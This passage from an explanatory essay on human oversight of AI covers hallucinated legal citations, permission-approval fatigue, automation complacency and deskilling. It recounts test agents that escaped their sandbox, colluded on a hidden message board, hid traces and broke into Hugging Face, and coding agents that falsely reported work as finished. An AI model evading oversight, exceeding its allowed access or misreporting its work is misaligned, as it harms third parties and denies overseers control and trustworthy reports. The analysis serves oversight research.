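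Britain has fewer recorded cases, but a similar range of people make the mistake there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred suspected or confirmed cases in October. Three months earlier, lawyers at the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, cited two nonexistent cases to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

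### Why one firm's warning did not protect the next

Sullivan & Cromwell had plenty of warning. It already had policies and compulsory training on AI use, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The commentator David Lat, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted that the firm advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI. Lat also pointed out that Boies Schiller, which caught the errors, had been the best-known elite firm to make the same mistake. Atherton lists a Boies Schiller brief from July 2025 that allegedly cited a nonexistent case.

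Even a personal warning may not be enough. After a court told an Alabama lawyer about one invented precedent, the lawyer promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, Scientific American reported. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in a Delaware case who responded to a complaint about fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Brinsa adds that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

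Most lawyers already know that models invent citations, and a general warning can't identify the false citation in their next brief, because the model will have invented a new one. Every firm therefore has to check every citation in every filing, however many other firms have been caught. After its apology, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its filings in the bankruptcy case and found no more errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The review was sensible, but it didn't help any other firm. Waymo, by contrast, could send every car the same update after the San Francisco power cut.

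The companies that make the models can reduce the error rate for everybody, and Charlotin thinks they have. But court records are of little help to them. Vaquill found that about four in five of the 587 US entries involving lawyers do not identify the AI tool, so nobody can tell from the database how many of the errors come from the same few models. ChatGPT is the most common tool named, though around 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering.

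### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Evidence can also stay scattered inside a single company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

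Many agents with unsolvable tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 then joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left their test environment, sometimes tried to hide traces of their actions, and took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

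People had seen parts of this coming for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI responders to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
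| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the intrusion |

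The repairs in early July included rebuilding the service, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had made another board and regained access to the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own servers, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

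The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. By 20 July, nearly eight weeks had passed since the first staff observations and 23 days since the alert of 27 June.

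### Why nobody put the pieces together

A shortage of people watching is only part of the explanation, since OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the intrusion. Each time, they treated it as a narrower problem than it was. On 27 June the on-call staff had to decide whether to stop one test. They knew about the message board, but the test was supposed to involve hacking, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. On 5 July the responders had to repair a broken service. On 17 July OpenAI was worried, as a customer, about its own data.

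The most useful information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The responders of 27 June had seen the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage were unaware that it existed or why it mattered. Had they known, they might have asked, before restarting the tests, what the agents were doing together. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

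OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

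Even a small random sample of transcripts would probably have included at least one from an agent involved. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 50,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were between 2.4% and 6% of them. A person who picked 100 transcripts at random after the board had filled up would have had at least a 91% chance of getting one or more from participants. That person would still have had to recognise what they were reading and tell someone with the authority to act.

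The agents were also far from independent. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the message board let them persuade one another. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the intrusion quickly joined in. A few refused, and some argued against particular tactics. An overseer who assumed the agents would misbehave independently would have expected isolated incidents, not hundreds of agents working on the same intrusion.

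OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening, but finding every copy took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. Six days later, they found another version still in use and shut it down too.

### Was it an ordinary security failure?

The incident can be seen as an ordinary security failure. The company had not isolated its systems adequately, staff did not pass on early warnings, and managers restarted a service before they understood what had gone wrong. The same failures occur when the intruders are human. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view, saying that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that familiar protections such as limited permissions remain vital. But it also calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without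 authorisation.

OpenAI had an interest in how the public saw the event. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that the company's July announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). An account that emphasises how capable the models were can distract from what the staff failed to do.

The ordinary explanation accounts well for the missed warnings but less well for the speed and scale of what followed. No person directed the agents, and the new message board went from its first message to an intrusion in under three days. An attack by a few human hackers might have given the staff more time to share what they had noticed. The two explanations are compatible, because the same slow handover between teams does more damage when hundreds of agents are sharing what they find.

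Outside investigators can settle only part of this. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They were unpaid and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they noted.

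Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the work that they did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or see OpenAI's report before it was published. The evidence about the agents' behaviour therefore has some outside support, but the account of which staff knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

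### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

The calculation for the thousand firms assumed that people review a fixed share of outputs, but someone outside the firm can lower that share. Many agents use "skills", reusable instruction files that they load when needed and that people copy from one another. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, looked in these files for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling an agent to proceed without asking the user or to keep going until it has finished.

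They analysed 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Sanko labelled or reviewed about 2,100 lines by hand, and the two then trained a classifier to label the rest. About one skill in seventeen contained an instruction that loosened oversight, while about one in six contained an instruction that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, 70% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, not just in limited settings such as automated tests. The classifier missed about four in ten loosening instructions and was wrong about three in ten of those it flagged, so the true share of skills with loosening instructions is probably somewhat higher.

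Most of these instructions have an innocent purpose, since an agent that keeps stopping for permission is slow to work with. But they were more common where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that ran system commands or installed software had about 1.8 times the odds of containing such an instruction, and they did not have more safeguards to compensate.

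If one in seventeen of the thousand email firms stopped reviewing because of such an instruction, the expected number of catches would fall only from 5 to about 4.7. If all thousand had copied the same skill, it would fall to zero. Real skills are closer to the second case than the average suggests. Of some 86,000 distinct loosening instructions, 960 accounted for half of all occurrences. About 93% of edited Skills kept the original's oversight instructions unchanged. Some of the people who edited them may have agreed with the instructions, and others may never have read them.

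The study is a snapshot, so it does not show that supervision loosens over time, and it counts files rather than how often agents use them. Skills that loosen supervision made up 5.8% of distinct files and 5.4% of all copies, so people did not copy them more than other skills. But one author's decision can still spread through copying and remove a check at many firms where nobody decided to remove it.

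Current tools are only of limited help to firms that want to find these instructions automatically. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners designed to find dangerous skills. The better one caught 46% of the loosening instructions, but only 27% of its warnings were correct. Almost a quarter of all its warnings were about instructions that told the agent to be more careful.

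## Why do people who are watching stop catching errors?

In the earlier calculation, each of the thousand owners recognised half of the mistakes in the replies they read, however many they had already read. But a real owner who has read 300 correct replies in a row will probably skim the next one. The owner still opens 1% of the replies but catches fewer of the mistakes in them.

Psychologists who study how people work with machines distinguish two problems. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right, as when a shop owner approves an AI assistant's reply to a customer after reading one line. Automation bias is following a system's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, an owner might read that a customer has 60 days to return a coat, remember that the shop allows 30, and send the reply anyway because the assistant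 is usually right. Telling people to read more carefully may reduce complacency, but it probably wouldn't help this owner, who has already read the reply carefully.

### Why attention drifts away from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and traced them to attention. People who supervise a system usually have other work to do, and checking takes time away from it. Checking a reliable system rarely reveals an error, so they gradually shift their attention to tasks where it makes a visible difference. Automation bias can arise in the same way, because people who trust a system's advice may never look at the evidence against it, or may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are as prone to both problems as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome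 complacency.

The reward for checking can be very small. If one reply in 200 is wrong and the owner recognises 80% of mistakes, they find one mistake in every 250 replies. At two minutes a reply, that is more than eight hours of reading for each mistake found.

People may miss a problem even when they look straight at it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had added a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked directly at it. The experiment involved no automation, so the result concerns attention in general. A reviewer who checks emails for rude language could miss a wrong return period for the same reason.

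### The early experiments

The classic evidence for complacency comes from a simple flight simulator. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran two experiments with 40 people, each of whom completed four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system caught a constant share of faults for some participants, and for others it alternated every ten minutes between a high share and a low one.

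After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught roughly a third of its failures, while people whose system kept changing caught roughly four-fifths. People with either system monitored the engine well when that was their only task. People therefore seem to become complacent only when they have competing work and a predictable system, and most people who supervise AI have both.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals on simulated flights. An automatic aid sometimes failed to announce a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unannounced problems and to follow the wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still missed as many unannounced problems. In an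 earlier experiment by members of the same group (1999), people with an aid responded to 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people who had only the instruments responded to 97%.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than the full gap, compared with working alone.

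People also defer to other people in this way. Shin cites another experiment in which physicians reading chest X-rays did about 40% worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the researchers said the advice came from an AI or from a human colleague.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents have brought complacency into ordinary office work. These agents also run commands, open files and connect to other services, and by default many ask the user's permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

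The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because most requests are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users may reject plans often simply because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

An experiment in the same publication is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But about five in six testers did not refuse the command even when it came early, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

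The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful at work. Anthropic also had a reason to want manual approval to look weak. It published the result to support a change to its product, in which an automatic classifier now reviews commands by default instead of the user.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it let through, or about 5%. People were therefore least useful on the commands the classifier missed, much as a builder and a checker can both fail on the same hard tasks.

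Surveys suggest that developers also approve agents' actions carelessly in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. An agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so developers need to review its requests to act as well as its code.

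Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent all developers. Developers who know the risks may also be more candid about their shortcuts.

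Careless approvals can also become permanent. Many tools let a user click "don't ask again", and Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either done so for system commands or switched off permission checks altogether. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

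*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than in the organisation's policy. It recommends checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit proposals, and testing whether they notice deliberately wrong ones. A log with an approval for every action doesn't show whether reviewers were careful or clicked without reading.

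### Checking finished work

Errors also get past people who check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with results. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five.

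In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory automatic check, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. For example, one faulty program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

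Inattention explains only some of the misses. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People also need to know the work well enough to guess where it might be wrong, and paying attention does not guarantee that they keep that knowledge.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The group with the intervening task had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The result is consistent with the 1993 experiment, in which people watched more closely when the automation kept changing.

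Some errors leave the final result looking right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

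Examining every step is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers use rules of thumb to cope with this kind of uncertainty. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these include assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone who looked only at the test would have accepted the fruit-fly analysis.

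An agent's summary of its work can also mislead reviewers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for example by saying a feature was finished when it did not work. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over time, but these false reports made up a growing share of them.

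Tang and colleagues could see in the conversation that someone had resolved the problem for only 9% of the episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. That high share is partly a result of the method and so is limited evidence that agents depend on human correction. The study counts an episode only if a developer objected, which leaves out most errors that agents fixed unprompted. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so it cannot measure how often developers miss them.

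### How a better system can let more errors through

If people check less as a system improves, the improvement can backfire. The share of outputs that reach customers with an undetected error is

Escaped errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose an email assistant gets one reply in 200 wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. One reply in 1,000 then goes out with an error. After an update, the assistant gets one in 400 wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only 40% of the mistakes. Now 1.5 replies in 1,000 go out with an error, 50% more than before.

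| Error rate | Share caught | Errors in 10,000 replies | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 in 400 | 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 in 400 | 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 in 400 | 40% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A manager who tracked only the mistakes that reviewers caught would see them fall from 40 to 10 and might conclude that the assistant had become four times as reliable. The same ambiguity affects the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Developers objected about 13 times per 100 messages when they used an agent inside a code editor, and about five times when they used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes per message, or the developers may have noticed fewer of them.

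In this example, more errors escape after the update only if the share the reviewer catches drops below 60%. If the error rate fell to one in 1,000, no more errors would escape than at the start, even if the reviewer stopped checking.

Improving a system is also less likely to let more errors through when people were already catching few of them. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers missed rose from about 83% to 95% as sessions went on, an increase that 13% fewer dangerous commands would have offset. The danger is greatest when people start out good at checking, as many professionals do, and the system becomes moderately better.

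A count of escaped errors also gives every error the same weight, however harmful it is. If an update removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the remaining mistakes could be more or less harmful than those removed. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them, even if they pay as much attention as before.

### Two routes to complacency

Widespread AI makes people complacent by giving them so many decisions to make. Someone who supervises 20 agents, each of which asks for permission 30 times a day, has 600 requests to answer. At one minute per request, that takes ten hours. Almost all the requests are harmless, so the person learns to approve them quickly, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this can happen within a single session. Adding agents makes the complacency worse even if none of them becomes more reliable.

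A deeply embedded AI can make people complacent even if it makes very few decisions, because it works well for years. Suppose the hospital's admissions system has a serious fault once every five years on average, and nurses stay for three years. About 55% of nurses will leave without having seen a serious fault. The nurses still working there have good reason to believe that the system works, and nothing in their daily routine gives them practice in doubting it.

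A deeply embedded system also influences where people look. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on how people interact with automation, notes that people can concentrate on other tasks when they know a system will warn them of critical situations. That is sensible while the warnings work. But if the hospital's system fails to flag a patient who needs urgent care, nurses who have learned to wait for its alerts may not look at the patient's chart. People in the flight experiments similarly missed problems that the automatic aid failed to announce.

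Inattention is easier to detect when people have too many decisions to approve than when a system has been reliable for years. Thousands of approvals leave records, so a manager can see whether people are taking two seconds over decisions that used to take thirty. When a system has almost no failures, the manager has little evidence of whether staff would notice one. Research on the long-term effect is also limited. Studies of coding agents measure what happens over hours or months, and participants in the 1993 experiment spent only two hours in the simulator. It is reasonable to infer from these results that attention keeps declining over years, but they do not demonstrate it.

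### When is it reasonable to check less?

Checking less is often the right decision. A check is worth making if

Error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

If one reply in 400 gives the wrong return period, each mistake costs the shop $20, and the owner would catch 80% of mistakes, then checking a reply saves four cents on average. But if a check takes two minutes and the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs a dollar. A mistake would have to cost $500 for reading every reply to break even. Some participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues reasoned this way, and one said the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

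The calculation depends on knowing the error rate, which people no longer learn once they stop checking. Suppose an update raises the assistant's error rate from one in 400 to one in 50. An owner who reads 1% of 40 daily replies and recognises half the mistakes will take 250 days on average to find the first one. The owner may have been right to check less before the update, but could go most of a year afterwards without seeing a reason to check more.

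Oversight also fails when the person who saves time by not checking doesn't bear the harm from a missed error. If all thousand firms have the same fault, one owner's report could spare the others the same loss, but an owner who counts only their own shop's $20 loss has no reason to look for it. In the hospital, a busy clerk who skips the check saves a minute but puts a patient at risk.

Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems approve more without review than other developers do, which suggests that people don't relax only where errors do little harm. Developers in the survey seemed somewhat more careful with passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often let agents read them without close review, a large share for such files, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools.

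Another defence is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who have used it for around 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

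That is plausible, and would be a sensible use of limited attention. But The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the increase is modest. An agent that no longer waits for approval may also take many more actions in one turn, so people could be interrupting more often per turn but less often per action. Interruptions also don't always catch errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

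Interrupting works only if people can see the problem in time to stop it. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can halt it and restore the old version. But nobody would have interrupted the fruit-fly analysis, because it appeared to be going well. People must also catch irreversible actions before they happen. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 to catch.

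## Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to take over?

A nurse who has stopped watching a system can start again when an alarm sounds, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. If the hospital's admissions system stops working, the clerks have to assign beds by hand immediately, using whatever they remember.

Some staff may have forgotten how to do the work without AI, and others may never have learned. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through letting a system exercise it. A hospital clerk who ran admissions on paper for ten years, but hasn't since the system arrived, might need only a few days of practice. A clerk who joined later would have to be taught, and the hospital may no longer employ anyone who could teach them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the expertise they would need to step in.

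Both clerks also face harder work than clerks did in the past. Suppose a clerk used to admit 100 patients a week, two of whom were difficult cases. Now the system handles everyone except the one patient in 1,000 whom it cannot place, so the clerk gets one patient every ten weeks, always a difficult one. Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation rested on this combination of harder cases and less practice.

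### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that relying on AI erodes experts' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared procedures from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out the first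 100 at each centre.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the tool arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

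Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the tool was introduced, so something else could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors were hurrying. The patients in the two periods may also have differed, and the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of them.

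The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but no higher than before the tool was introduced, which is a further reason for caution. If the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, detection would have fallen on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues instead propose that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at detection. The figures fit either explanation.

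The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Shazia Siddique, a physician interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, took this to mean that the best performers are most at risk. It could equally be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. Siddique also noted that cancer detection did not fall. The doctors found six cancers before the tool arrived and eight afterwards, too few to support a firm conclusion.

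Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors had decades of practice, and they still did almost half of their procedures without AI after the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to argue against other trends over time as the cause, but it is also evidence against a loss of ability. They explain the fall by saying that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and probably easier to reverse.

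### Attempts to find the effect again

A Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with those in the Polish study. Mori was also the senior author of that study.

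| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse without AI than it had at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary. But the Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of someone taking over from a failed system, who has no time to readjust. The Norwegian average covers months of work after the AI was removed, so the doctors could have done poorly in the first week without it showing in the average.

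The trial could also have missed a real decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the year and a half or so between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

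A three-year Japanese study also found that detection without AI did not decline. However, Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients when the AI was off and in 0.7% when it was on. They suggested that the tool may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese researchers responded in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation.

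*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. It is therefore plausible but unproven that experienced doctors lose skill by relying on AI.

### Skills that people never learn

Evidence about learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a model that is now outdated but could fully solve both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

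The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise about one time in a hundred. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

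The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that the programmers without AI got more practice, because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. But seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the group without AI, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity more than how they used the assistant.

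Anthropic sells AI coding tools and sponsored the trial, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The main limitation is that the session lasted about an hour and the programmers were told to work as fast as they could. The trial shows that people learned less from their first tasks, but they might have caught up after a month of using the library.

Other studies with weaker designs suggest the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last phase. People who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help, which could explain this result, but the researchers also found that making help cheaper led people to ask more often.

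*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those linked to elite competitions that forbid AI. People who must eventually perform without AI may use it to support their practice, while others use it instead of practising. Alternatively, the competitions may select people who would have learned well anyway.

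None of this measures what is happening across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but do not show what they learned. Medicine has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped trainees while they were using it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

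### What pilots keep and what they lose

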